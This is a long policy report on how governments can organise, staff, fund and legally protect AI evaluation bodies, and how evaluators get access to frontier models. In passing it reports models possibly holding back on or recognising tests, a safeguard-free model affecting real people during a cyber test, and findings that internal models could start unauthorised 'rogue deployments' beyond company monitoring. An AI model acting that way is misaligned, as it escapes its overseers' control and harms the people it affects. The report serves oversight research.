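A university's reputation can also cause trouble when a client wants to use it to support a claim. In 1952 the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tested the battery additive AD-X2 at the request of the Senate's small business committee. The product's supporters took the results as proof that the Bureau of Standards was wrong. MIT later told Congress that the tests should not be treated as evidence for the product, but by then the apparent conflict between two respected laboratories had helped Ritchie's campaign. A university that tests AI for a government should insist on publishing its own interpretation of the results on the day the client releases them.

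### Laboratories run under contract

The United States has about 40 federally funded research and development centres, many of which began during the Cold War. An agency may set one up when the centre would meet a long-term need better than the agency's own staff or an ordinary contractor could. The agency pays for the work, and an outside organisation employs the scientists. This is usually a university or a non-profit, though companies help run some of the national laboratories. Each agreement lasts up to five years, and the agency must review the centre before renewing it.

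The federal procurement rules offer these centres a bargain. They can see government secrets and companies' confidential data that a normal contractor could not. In return they accept several restrictions:

- They must work in the public interest, "with objectivity and independence".
- They must be free of organisational conflicts of interest, such as judging a product that their parent organisation sells.
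- They must disclose their affairs fully to the agency that sponsors them.
- They may not compete with private firms for most federal contracts.

Because these centres are barred from competing with companies for contracts, a company can show one its designs without worrying that the centre will use them to bid against it. AI developers have the same worry about their models. The centres' employees can hold security clearances, and federal pay scales do not apply to them because they are not civil servants.

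The Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, which the Defense Department has sponsored since 1984, has long run a centre that receives reports of security flaws in software and passes them to the manufacturer. The centre normally publishes a flaw 45 days after the first report, whether or not the manufacturer has fixed it. This gives companies time to act but prevents them from keeping the flaw secret. AI evaluators also have to decide when to disclose the flaws they find, and could adopt a similar rule, with exceptions for flaws too dangerous to describe.

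The institute has also worked on AI evaluation. In 2024 its staff and OpenAI employees jointly wrote *Considerations for Evaluating Large Language Models for Cybersecurity Tasks*, which sensibly argued that evaluators should give models realistic tasks, because a model can pass a quiz on hacking without being able to hack. But the conflict rules can miss the less direct conflict that such collaboration creates, since the institute might one day have to judge the products of its co-authors' employer.

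Its independence from government is less clear. In 2014 two of its researchers planned to tell a security conference how to identify people using Tor, a network that hides users' identities. The organisers cancelled the talk because the institute and the university had not approved the material for release. A federal judge later confirmed that the Defense Department had paid for the research and that investigators had obtained a suspect's internet address from the institute by subpoena. The institute's duty to be objective did not give the researchers a right to publish, and outsiders still don't know whether the sponsor had any say in the cancellation.

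The national laboratories have an even stronger claim to test AI for the most dangerous uses. Only people with the right clearances can tell whether a model's answer about a nuclear weapon is correct. The Energy Department's nuclear security agency and its laboratories have worked with Anthropic on this kind of testing, and together they built a filter that separates dangerous nuclear questions from harmless ones. Anthropic reported that the filter was 96% accurate in early tests.

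Los Alamos National Laboratory, which two university systems and a non-profit run through a joint company, has worked with OpenAI. In 2024 they announced a study of whether GPT-4o could help novices and experts carry out ordinary biology procedures, chosen as safe stand-ins for dangerous ones. Few evaluators outside the AI companies have a leading model running on their own machines, but in 2025 OpenAI agreed to install one of its models on a Los Alamos supercomputer for scientists at the nuclear weapons laboratories to use in research.

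That arrangement makes the laboratory a customer as well as a tester. The Energy Department, which sponsors the laboratory, also leads a national programme to speed up science with AI. A laboratory that depends on a model for its research has a reason to stay on good terms with the developer, even if it has no financial conflict of interest. A contractor-run laboratory would need a separate team to evaluate AI, with its own budget and managers who are not also negotiating for access to the next model.

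### Government and industry each pay half

The Health Effects Institute in Boston openly takes money from industry and tries to balance it with government money. The US Environmental Protection Agency and vehicle makers, which had been accusing each other of biased science, founded it in 1980 to study the health effects of exhaust fumes and agreed to pay half each. A committee of independent scientists, rather than the funders, selects and oversees the research. A second committee, which had no part in that work, reviews the results. The institute publishes every study with the second committee's comments and makes no policy recommendations.

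Its best-known test came from a dispute over confidential data. The Six Cities study, which Harvard researchers published in 1993, followed 8,111 adults for 14 to 16 years. After adjustment for smoking and other differences, the death rate was 26% higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted. The EPA relied on the study when it set its first limits on fine particles in 1997. Industry groups and members of Congress demanded the data, but Harvard had promised the participants confidentiality.

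Harvard asked the Health Effects Institute to arrange an independent check. The institute chose a team led by Daniel Krewski, a statistician at the University of Ottawa, and Harvard gave the team full access to the data. The team first checked a sample of the computer records against the original questionnaires and death certificates, and repeated the original calculations. It then tried different statistical models and looked for other explanations, such as differences in income, climate or other pollutants.

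In 2000 the team reported a 28% difference in death rates, almost the same as Harvard's figure. It also found a larger effect among people with less education, which the original study had not made clear.

The political argument continued after the check. In 2013 the House science committee subpoenaed the EPA for the data, and its chairman still called the research "secret science". But anyone who wanted to dismiss the finding now had to explain why a second team, partly funded by carmakers, had reached the same answer.

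AI evaluators could use a similar procedure. Under a confidentiality agreement, a second team could rerun a classified test or re-examine an unreleased model, and publish whether it got the same result. The second team would have to work faster, because the reanalysis took about three years and developers replace their models within months. The evaluator could keep the test records and a working copy of the model for the second team to use, if the developer allowed it.

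The funding arrangement would be harder to copy. Many carmakers shared the industry's half of the bill, but only a few companies build the most capable AI models, so any one of them could cause a crisis by refusing to pay. A compulsory levy would solve that. But equal shares also worked because the EPA and the carmakers wanted different answers. A government that has invested in AI companies, or is counting on them for economic growth, may want the same reassuring answer as the industry, and splitting the bill equally would then no longer balance opposing interests.

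## Hiring and keeping technical staff

Wherever a government houses AI evaluation, it needs the same few kinds of specialist, many of whom could earn far more at the companies whose models they would test. It can instead offer them access to secret information and unreleased models, and the chance to advise a minister who will listen. It also has to consider recruits' obligations to their last employer and their hopes for their next job.

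### The skills an evaluation team needs

The US centre has six teams, which NIST's *Careers at CAISI* describes as small. They cover the security of AI agents, chemistry and biology, hacking, general capabilities, the use of AI in real workplaces, and partnerships.

Machine-learning engineers matter most for getting an accurate result. They build the software that lets a model use tools and work through a long task, and a model can score much lower if that software is poor. A weak engineer may therefore report a dangerous model as harmless. Hacking specialists design realistic targets and check whether an attack worked. Biologists and chemists judge whether a model's instructions would succeed in a laboratory. Statisticians decide how many attempts are enough and whether a test measures what it is supposed to.

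Secure computing is easier to neglect because it produces no findings. The UK institute was advertising for a chief information security officer in January 2024, according to WiredGov. Two and a half years later, when its agents attacked real targets, it still had no live monitoring.

A small evaluation unit can borrow some specialists from other agencies. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, expects the US centre to develop tests for chemical, biological and nuclear risks with agencies that already employ the experts. Engineers and security staff are harder to share because the unit needs them every day.

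### Pay and hiring rules

| Employer | Post | Yearly pay |
|---|---|---|
| US centre | Research engineer or scientist, 2026 | $121,785–197,200 |
| UK institute | Chief research officer, 2026 | £230,000–240,000 |
| UK institute | Research engineer or scientist, 2025 | About £65,000–145,000 |
| UK institute | Engagement officer (not technical), 2026 | £40,415–48,620 |
| Universities and consortia working with NIST | Research associate | $60,000–120,000 |
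| Leading AI developers | Research engineer, 2025 | Often above $300,000, plus shares |

The American range comes from NIST's *Research EngineerScientist, Agent Security*, and its upper end is roughly the ceiling of the general federal pay scale. IFP argues that the centre must pay senior researchers more by using special authorities for top scientists, but those authorities raised the limit to only about $226,000 in 2025.

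Britain has been more flexible on pay for its most senior staff. The salary in the AI Security Institute's *Chief Research Officer* advert is roughly $300,000, more than the prime minister's. Below that level the institute pays no better than the US centre, and it offers less to staff without technical skills, as its *Transformative AI Engagement Officer* advert shows.

Other institutions face different pay limits. A statutory body can set its own pay if the legislature writes that power into its statute, as Congress has done for some financial regulators. Contractor-run laboratories have the most room to raise pay. The US government caps what it reimburses for each contractor employee, but the cap was above $600,000 in 2024, and few laboratory scientists earn close to that. Universities usually pay the least. SURA's *NIST PREP Research Associate in Performance of Machine Learning and AI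 Implementation* offered $84,480 for AI work at NIST, and Sigma Xi's *Assistant Research Scientist (PREP0003709)* gave the wider range in the table for a similar post.

Slow hiring can lose a candidate as easily as low pay. The Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) reports that the AI specialists the UK institute wanted were used to going from application to first day in about a week. British law normally requires civil service jobs to go to the best candidate in an open competition, which can take months. The commission, which enforces that rule, can make exceptions, and in 2024 it tried a new kind, "class approvals", with the institute. The institute could fill a small number of posts of an agreed type without open competition if candidates passed several technical and behavioural interviews. The commission monitored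 the results, then let the institute fill more posts this way and offered the method to other organisations.

Ministers can bring in specialists without competition, but only for up to two years, according to Gould (2025) in *Civil Servants*. A tester hired this way may be looking for another job just as they have learned the work.

The US centre has recruited under direct-hire authority, which covers occupations with a severe shortage of candidates. Managers can choose any qualified applicant without ranking all the applicants or giving preference to veterans. NIST advertised posts that it could extend for up to four years without a new competition. The centre accepts only US citizens, which excludes many of the AI researchers working in America. The AI Security Institute says it may be able to hire people of any nationality.

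Recruits to American agencies may also have to serve a one-year trial, after which they lose their jobs unless the agency certifies in writing that keeping them "advances the public interest". The trial lets managers remove poor performers, but a tester with an unwelcome finding is also easiest to dismiss during that first year.

### How many specialists the budgets can support

IFP's cost model for the US centre makes it possible to estimate what $10 million a year buys. The estimate assumes that:

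- the average salary is $195,200, and each employee costs $350,000 once benefits and NIST's running costs are included
- other overheads add 10%
- outside contracts add another 10% of that subtotal, and computing adds 8%
- there is one support employee for every eight specialists, the middle of IFP's range

Each employee then costs:

$350,000 × 1.10 × 1.18 = $454,300

At this cost per person, $10 million would pay for 22 people, about 20 of them specialists. That is three or four specialists for each of the centre's six teams. Raising the average salary to $300,000, to compete better with developers, would cut the total to 14 people on the same assumptions.

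The British budget is about eight times as large, at $80 million, which would pay for 176 people, including 156 specialists. But the institute reports only "100+" technical staff. It probably spends a much larger share on things other than staff, since it also funds outside research and runs expensive tests on AI agents. The table shows what happens if computing, contracts and grants take half the budget instead of about 15%.

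| Yearly budget | Specialists, if 15% goes on computing and contracts | Specialists, if 50% goes on computing, contracts and grants |
|---|---|---|
| US centre, $10m | 20 | 12 |
| US centre with its loan, $15m | 29 | 17 |
| UK institute, $80m | 156 | 92 |

The estimates are rough. The model gives every employee the same salary, which is too high for support staff and too low for senior researchers, and it applies American costs to Britain. The institute also has priority access to public supercomputers that its own budget may not pay for.

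The middle row is included because the US centre recently had more than its regular $10 million. A government technology fund lent it another $10 million, spread over the 2025 and 2026 financial years, so IFP puts its 2026 funding at about $15 million. That is why Transformer reported in July that the UK institute had almost six times the centre's funding, while ABC News put it at about eight times in November.

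NIST updated the centre's careers page on 30 September 2026, the last day of the financial year, and the page listed every team as "not hiring at this time". In March the centre had still been looking for AI experts, according to *NIST’s CAISI Seeks Partners to Advance AI Action Plan Priorities* (Smith, 2026). The end of the loan could explain the change, since without replacement money the centre could afford about a third fewer people. However, the centre was also waiting for a permanent head and a possible move to the White House.

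The administration asked Congress for $27 million for 2027, enough for about 59 people on the same assumptions. IFP thinks the centre needs at least $84 million to do everything in Trump's AI Action Plan. FedScoop reported that Representative Jay Obernolte proposed an amendment to raise the funding to $100 million but withdrew it, saying nobody could yet know exactly what the centre would need.

### Headcount and turnover since 2023

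Transformer reported in July 2026 that the UK institute had more than three times as many staff as the US centre. If that ratio is for technical staff, the centre had about 30, which fits the estimate for a $15 million budget.

The centre nearly lost most of its staff in early 2025. *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration’s reported targeting of standards agency* (Meyer, 2025) described reports that the administration would dismiss as many as 500 of NIST's roughly 3,400 employees. The cuts targeted employees on probation, which usually lasts a year, and most of the AI institute's staff were on probation because the institute was so new.

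In March 2025 NIST dismissed 73 probationary employees. Axios (2025) reported that none were technical staff and that 42 worked in offices dealing with the CHIPS and Science Act, which subsidises semiconductor manufacturing. Route Fifty describes the 42 as people NIST had hired under that law, which also lets it recruit technical experts. The AI evaluation team therefore seems to have lost almost no one. A new evaluation body remains exposed to cuts to probationary staff for its first year or two, and a government could reduce the risk by giving the founding staff fixed terms that a general layoff can't end.

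Turnover among the centre's leaders has been worse. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025, and two more heads came and went between April and July 2026. ABC News also mentions other departures but doesn't say how many. But Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's alignment work, was still the centre's head of AI safety in July 2026. His presence helps explain why Transformer described the centre's technical talent as among the strongest in Washington.

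The UK institute has also changed leaders. It appointed an interim director from GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, in September 2025, and Henry de Zoete later took over. Neither body appears to publish how many testers leave each year, so outsiders can't tell which keeps its staff better.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, say the institute has attracted top technical people despite paying less than the private sector. Their evidence is the Civil Service Commission's account of its own scheme, which the Commission has an obvious reason to praise. Still, the institute's growth shows that lower pay doesn't have to prevent recruitment when the work is interesting and hiring is quick.

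### Testers who come from developers and go back

Few people outside the largest developers have trained or tested the most capable models, so evaluators recruit from those companies. At the UK institute, one research director came from Google DeepMind, and Jade Leung, the vice-chair, previously led a governance team at OpenAI. Staff also move from evaluators to developers. Kelly joined Anthropic after leaving the US institute, which had tested Anthropic's models.

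Such moves don't prove that anyone softened a finding. The UK institute published awkward results about OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra while Leung was still its chief technology officer. The more likely problem is that a tester who hopes to work for a developer in two years will avoid a fight over a borderline result. Short government contracts make this worse, because everyone on them will soon need another job.

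Governments have four main tools, and each makes recruitment harder in its own way.

Divestment means selling shares in the companies an evaluator tests. Employees of AI developers earn shares gradually, and these can be worth more than their salaries. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that a researcher named Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after four months, before reaching the six months required for any of his shares to vest. He said he had nothing left to gain from raising the company's valuation. Someone who leaves after several years may hold shares worth millions of dollars. The US centre requires recruits to disclose their finances within 30 days and annually after that, and federal law bars officials from working on matters that affect their own holdings. Selling removes that conflict, but recruits give up any future gains, and shares in a private company may be hard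 to sell. The US government lets officials postpone the capital gains tax when it makes them sell, which lowers the cost a little.

Recusal bars testers from working on their former employer's models, typically for a year. Recruits give up almost nothing, but the rule can leave a small team unable to do its work. If a team of three has one member from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, only the third can work on both companies' models. A team of 15 could easily find replacements. The UK institute can apply stricter recusal rules than the US centre simply because it is larger.

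Cooling-off periods can apply before or after a government job. If EFSA's two-year entry rule had applied to AI, it would have excluded Collin Burns, who came to the US centre from Anthropic. A waiting period after leaving more directly addresses the risk that hopes of a future job will influence staff, but recruits will expect compensation. Six months of paid leave after a three-year term would add a sixth to the salary bill. If the government doesn't pay for the leave, people with mortgages may decline the job.

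Under a secondment, another organisation lends a specialist for a limited time. American agencies can borrow people from universities, non-profits and federally funded laboratories, and NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* also lists guest researcher arrangements. A research director at the UK institute also leads a laboratory at Oxford. Seconded staff can keep their permanent posts, but the lender still has influence over them. Borrowing staff from a developer would be much riskier, because they would return to a company whose rivals had shown the evaluator confidential models. Those rivals might then refuse access.

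For most evaluators, sensible rules would allow recent developer employees to join, but would require staff to sell their shares and keep away from a former employer's models for a year. The evaluator would also pay senior testers to wait a few months before joining a developer. Hiring from developers also depends on politicians accepting the recruits, and Burns's removal may discourage other candidates from Anthropic.

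### What AI agents can take over

AI agents now write test software, run models through thousands of tasks and read the transcripts. This should let a small evaluator do much more, but it also shifts spending from salaries to computing. Suppose the US centre tripled its computing budget from 8% to 24% of staff and overhead costs. Its $10 million would then support about 17 specialists instead of 20. If agents doubled what each specialist got done, those 17 would do the work of 34 without them.

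IFP expects the number of engineers to fall after the first wave of tests, because a test can run for many years before it needs major changes. That looks optimistic, since by 2026 the best Chinese and American models scored almost the same on one of the centre's mathematics tests. Agents can help write harder tests, but people still have to decide what those tests should measure.

Evaluators also need people to check results. They have to find out whether a model solved a problem properly, guessed until something worked, or failed because the question was faulty. AI graders can grade the answers first, but people still have to check their grades, as the joint multilingual tests showed. A model that misses a trick when taking a test may also miss it when grading one. An evaluator that uses a developer's model to grade the same developer's products is also less independent. It can reduce this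 problem by using models from several companies as graders and having people recheck a random sample of the grades.

Some work will be hard to hand over to AI agents, however capable they become. Ministers need a named person to sign a finding and answer questions about it. Someone with a security clearance has to decide which attackers to test for, and someone has to stop a test when an agent leaves its environment. An uplift study still needs human volunteers, and staff to keep them safe. A team of 20 with good agents could probably cover more models than a team of 40 could in 2024. But it would still need at least two people for each kind of danger, so that if one resigned or was recused, the other could judge the result.

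## Getting access to AI models

Even the best testers can report only on what a developer lets them see, which can range from the public product to the company's internal tools. Deeper access allows better tests, but it also gives the institution housing the evaluator more to protect.

### Six levels of access

The table is ordered roughly from the least access to the most. Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them can run it.

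| Access | What an evaluator can find out | Security the host needs |
|---|---|---|
| The public product | What ordinary users get, and how well the safeguards hold | Little, apart from keeping test questions secret |
| The same product before release | The same, but early enough to fix a weakness or warn people | Confidentiality, and accounts for a few named staff |
| A version with safeguards removed | What the model could do for someone who got round them | Sealed test networks and live monitoring |
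| Reasoning records and training information | Why the model acted as it did, and what its training rewarded | Protection of trade secrets |
| Model weights | How the model works inside, and what further training could bring out | Defences against foreign intelligence services |
| Models used only inside the company | Dangers that arise before release or without one | Usually, staff who work on the company's premises and equipment |

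Early access is often short. The non-profit evaluator METR (2026) had ten business days with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and used five tasks to judge whether the model could greatly speed up AI research. METR called the evaluation preliminary and did not assess whether the model behaves as intended. An evaluator with so little time needs working tests before its access begins.

Developers also remove safeguards for their own tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 describes a simulated covert influence campaign that the company ran with a "helpful-only" version, which had less safety training.

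When a model is tested without its safeguards, the host has to prevent harm. In July 2026, the UK institute tested Mythos 5 with its safeguards off and with internet access, and the model affected real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). A host should request this kind of access only if it can seal its test network.

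Reasoning records are the notes that many models write while working towards an answer. Customers often see only a summary. The full record gives an evaluator a better chance of telling whether a model failed a task because it couldn't do it or because it held back, and whether it behaved well because it suspected a test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. The records are imperfect evidence, because they can leave out what led to the model's answer.

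Weights are the hardest to protect. A thief could remove the safeguards, and the developer could not recall the copy. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK institute, has warned that even the AI companies could not stop a hostile state from stealing their models (Butcher, 2026, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*). A small agency would probably do no better. A nuclear weapons laboratory such as Los Alamos, which already runs an OpenAI model on its own supercomputer, is a more plausible host.

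Several developers publish their models' weights, so evaluators can get these without asking permission. The UK's AI Security Institute found that two recent Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. An evaluator can therefore study hacking in depth without any developer's cooperation, but only on models about half a year behind the best.

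Attackers already target evaluators. METR (2026) disclosed that thieves took one of its access keys in March and used up a large amount of credit on public models. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection METR had accidentally exposed. METR believes they got nothing sensitive, but it called both incidents near misses and increased its security spending.

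### Agreements based on goodwill

Most government evaluators get early access because developers agree to give it. In August 2024 the US centre signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that provided for access to major new models before and after release, and for joint research on risks. The current terms are harder to establish because the centre has removed documents about its agreements from public view.

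The British government signed memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025. They are not legally binding, and they also cover the use of the companies' AI in public services, so the government is also a possible customer of both firms. The UK institute also has a research agreement with Google DeepMind, which provides for shared access to models and data and for joint publications. The research covered by the agreement includes how to monitor a model's reasoning.

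A developer that cooperates voluntarily can provide help that would be hard to specify in law, such as an engineer's help in getting the best performance out of a model. But the evaluator has no remedy if the developer changes its mind.

### Pressure from Washington

Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 invited developers to give the US government up to 30 days with their most powerful models, but did not compel them to.

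Later that month, Anthropic switched off its Mythos and Fable models after the Commerce Department imposed export controls on them. According to *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026), the department was concerned that people could bypass the models' safeguards. This showed developers what the government could do to a company that displeased it, which made the voluntary scheme harder to refuse.

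According to a CNBC report relayed in *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026), by July the administration was also deciding who else could use the most capable models. Anthropic and OpenAI had each been choosing which organisations could use their restricted hacking models, and now needed the government to approve their lists. The White House called participation voluntary, but CNBC's sources disagreed.

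Government pressure on developers works quickly and needs no new law. But it leaves developers without a clear right of appeal, and outsiders can't check the terms because the testing framework is secret. Few other governments could apply the same pressure, since the most capable models come from American companies. Officials can also use this pressure to make a developer deny access to other evaluators.

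### The EU's legal power to evaluate

Under the EU's AI Act, the AI Office has been able to evaluate general-purpose models since August 2026. It may do so on either of two grounds:

- the documents it has obtained from the developer are not enough to judge whether the developer is complying with the Act
- it is investigating a large-scale danger, particularly after a warning from its scientific panel

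The Office can then demand access to the model through the kind of API that customers use, or by other technical means, including access to the source code. It can appoint outside experts to do the testing. Its request must give reasons and a deadline, and a developer that refuses can be fined.

By late November 2026 the Office had sent companies formal questions, but there was no public sign that it had used its power to compel an evaluation. It had held that power for only four months, and the threat of a compulsory evaluation may have made companies answer more fully.

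The power can't replace early access, because the Act generally exempts work before release. A developer can also comply with a demand without being helpful, for example by supplying the model on time but leaving the testers to work out how to make it perform well. A team with little experience could then underestimate the model's capabilities.

### The 17-day block on British testing

On 24 September 2026 Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the UK institute until the US government had tested them. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, reports that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. Sean Cairncross, who heads that office, had also helped stop the US centre's public reports. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg the next day.

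A senior American official told Politico that the aim was to secure US systems before partners received the models. The official said this had been the policy for every new frontier model, "because they're American companies". The policy makes some sense, because a government that learns first what a model can break into has time to repair its own networks. But the UK institute tests models in confidence and reports weaknesses to their developers, so delaying its tests could leave some weaknesses undiscovered.

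On 11 October The Telegraph reported that the White House had reversed its decision. Butcher's summary attributes the reversal to behind-the-scenes lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister. Neither Trump's representatives nor the two companies immediately responded when Reuters asked about the reversal, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The next day the British government announced that the institute was evaluating the latest models, which supported the story.

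Cavanaugh and Camilleri count 17 days from the first newspaper report to the second, so their figure doesn't measure how long the institute went without access. The institute lacked access to one model for much longer than that.

| Model | Released in 2026 | UK institute's access before release |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 | 1 September, to approved US organisations | None |
| OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | Not blocked; the institute tested it that week |
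| Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 September | Reportedly none; not confirmed |
| OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | 22 September | Reportedly none; not confirmed |

Mythos 5.1 is the only clear case. Jones reports that it was the first model Anthropic had released without submitting it to the institute. At least 40 days passed between its release and the news of the reversal. Butcher writes that the White House's instruction prompted Anthropic to restrict the model. This is possible if officials gave the instruction privately more than three weeks before Politico reported it. Anthropic may also have acted out of caution after the export controls in June.

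The evidence on the other three models is weaker. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) linked them to the request because they had come out two days before the report, but neither company confirmed this. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names METR and Frontier Design among the model's outside testers and doesn't mention the institute. This omission fits the reports but doesn't prove them, because the list was incomplete. Google DeepMind's position is also unclear. Butcher includes it among the companies whose models the institute could test again, although the reported request named only OpenAI and Anthropic.

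The institute could still have used Fable 5.1, the publicly available version of Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 explains that the two are the same model, but Fable 5.1 has stricter safeguards on subjects such as biology and hacking. The institute therefore lost early access and the less restricted version, which had set it apart from an ordinary customer.

The institute's legal form made little difference. If Parliament had given it a right to demand models, Anthropic would have faced conflicting demands from two governments, and it would probably have obeyed the one that had forced it to switch off its best models in June. A British right of access would still have given ministers some bargaining power, especially if it let them keep an untested model off the British market. The EU's version of that threat is stronger because its market is larger, though a developer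 might respond by not releasing the model there.

Being part of a ministry may have helped, because the institute had a minister to lobby for it. An independent statutory body would have needed a minister's help too, since only governments could settle the dispute. A country without a leading developer should therefore seek an agreement with the developer's home government as well as with the developer. The US centre doesn't need an agreement with a foreign government, but its access also depends on the White House.

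### What non-profit evaluators get

Some non-profit evaluators now seem to have more access to developers' internal work than most government institutes do. METR's access to Anthropic's work, for example, has grown. In a 2025 pilot, METR reviewed the company's report on whether its models might commit sabotage. METR saw an unredacted draft of an internal review, sample data from earlier tests, and evidence behind a decision about Claude Opus 4. However, it could not publish Anthropic's answers to a checklist of assumptions that METR expected its assessment to depend on.

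METR (2026) read the full version of a later sabotage report in early 2026 and published its own review. For a separate review of the risks from automated research, it saw five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version and got answers to more than two dozen questions. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR tries to point out where its conclusions rest on evidence that readers can't see. Government evaluators could easily adopt this practice.

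The terms for the September test of Opus 5.5 were less favourable to METR. It worked under an unpaid agreement and wrote the first draft of its summary. Anthropic could then review and edit the text, and METR approved the final version. METR disclosed this at the top of the summary, but readers can't tell what Anthropic changed.

In October Anthropic began giving a METR team what its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) calls "employee-like access". The company had promised this in September and also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which developers pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR staff work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. METR will publish its risk assessments, but Anthropic can require it to remove certain sensitive findings.

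OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations on 16 November, which Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describes in detail. One of them, Apollo Research, is sending six people for four months to study whether models could secretly work against the company. They will see selected unreleased models, training data and monitoring systems. Apollo's terms on publication are unusually specific:

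- OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.
- Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions and what readers can check.
- Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.
- If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

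The third term is restrictive, because employees often know about problems that nobody has written down. But the fourth term makes a refusal visible, and any government evaluator should want the first term in its own agreements.

Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements but argued that they fall short of a pledge by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to give evaluators the same access as employees. METR, for example, will examine misbehaviour in only one training run. That run is OpenAI's largest of its kind, though, and METR can set its own priorities within it. Goodfire, another of the four, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers, which Mowshowitz thought looked more like contract work.

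Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has over it. By METR's own account, some of its staff have strong social ties to AI companies. It also works from a research centre that hosts some of those companies' employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but the evaluators lack the supervisors' legal authority. Companies can withdraw the UK institute's access as easily as METR's, so this is a weakness of all voluntary access, not just access for non-profits. Social ties to the companies matter more for METR, because a government can impose conflict-of-interest rules on its own staff by law. A government that relies on a non-profit's findings could require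 similar rules in return for funding or official recognition.

### Models used only inside the company

Testing a model just before release is late, because the developer's staff may already have used it for weeks or months to write code and run experiments. The UK institute warned in its letter of 29 November that developers had begun using AI to help build new models. A developer may therefore have used a model to help design its successor before outsiders get their ten days with it. If the developer never releases the model, a test tied to release never happens.

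Internal use has its own dangers, because a model used inside a company may have access to the company's computers and source code, and perhaps to the systems that monitor it. In 2026 METR studied this risk at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic, with the companies' cooperation. According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*, METR concluded that models at all four had the means, motive and opportunity to start "minimal rogue deployments", which are small operations that a model runs for its own purposes without the company's permission. One METR researcher, placed inside Anthropic to look for weaknesses, found several that a model could exploit.

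An outside evaluator with access to only the finished model could not have found those weaknesses, because they depended on how the company had set up its computers and monitoring as well as on what the models could do.

Current rules mostly don't cover models that are used only inside the company. The EU AI Act generally doesn't treat a model as on the market if the company uses it only for internal work that isn't essential to a product and doesn't affect people's rights. The American order's 30-day period comes before a developer shares a model with other trusted partners, so a model that stays inside the company need not enter the scheme. Anthropic's August risk report covered unreleased models, but the company wrote it and decided what to remove from the public version.

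A government could require developers to give its evaluator access to a new model when their staff start using it for important work. The developer would notify the evaluator, which could send people to inspect the monitoring and test the model on the developer's equipment. Testing the model there would avoid moving the weights to a less secure site. The evaluator would need enough staff to station some at each major developer, and should rotate them so that they don't come to see themselves as the developer's colleagues. It would also need a legal right to enter, because a developer is most likely to refuse a visit when it has something to hide.

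## Legal protection for the head, the budget and the results

A right to enter a developer's offices lets evaluators gather evidence. Whether they can report it without losing their jobs, their funding or control of the text of their reports depends on other clauses in the founding law. Each of these clauses blocks a particular kind of pressure but has a weak point.

| Clause | Pressure it blocks | How people get round it |
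|---|---|---|
| A board or parliamentary committee must agree to the appointment | A minister choosing a loyalist | Leaving the post to an acting head |
| Dismissal only for listed reasons | Dismissal over an unwelcome finding | Abolishing the post, or pressing its holder to resign |
| A long term without renewal | Softening findings to win a second term | Filling the post just before an election |
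| A budget fixed for several years | Cuts after a bad report | Adding duties without money |
| A duty to publish by a deadline | Suppression and delay | Never ordering the test, or never finishing the report |
| A closed list of reasons for withholding | Calling an embarrassing result sensitive | Stretching "security" or "trade secret" |
| Conflict-of-interest rules | Companies influencing testers | Hidden interests, or hints of a later job |
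| Outside review | Weak or slanted work going unnoticed | Choosing friendly reviewers, or denying them documents |

### Keeping the head in post

Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), which writes the official economic forecasts, offers one model for protecting the head. The chancellor chooses the OBR's chair but needs the consent of the House of Commons Treasury Committee to appoint or dismiss them. Government MPs usually hold a majority on the committee, so it is more likely to embarrass a chancellor than to block the decision. A similar rule would still make it hard to remove the head of an AI evaluation body within days, as the White House did with Collin Burns at the US centre.

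The head of the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, serves a single 15-year term. That is longer than any president can serve, and the head never has to seek reappointment. EFSA's director needs the board's support to be reappointed for another five years. Fifteen years is probably too long in a field that changes as fast as AI, but a single term of six or seven years would still outlast most governments.

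These clauses don't help when the post is vacant. The US centre has had an acting head since July 2026, and acting heads rarely have a fixed term to protect. The House Science Committee bill would require the first director to be named within three months of enactment, but that deadline wouldn't apply to later vacancies. A law could also let a deputy fill any vacancy with the same protection as a permanent head.

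### Keeping the money flowing

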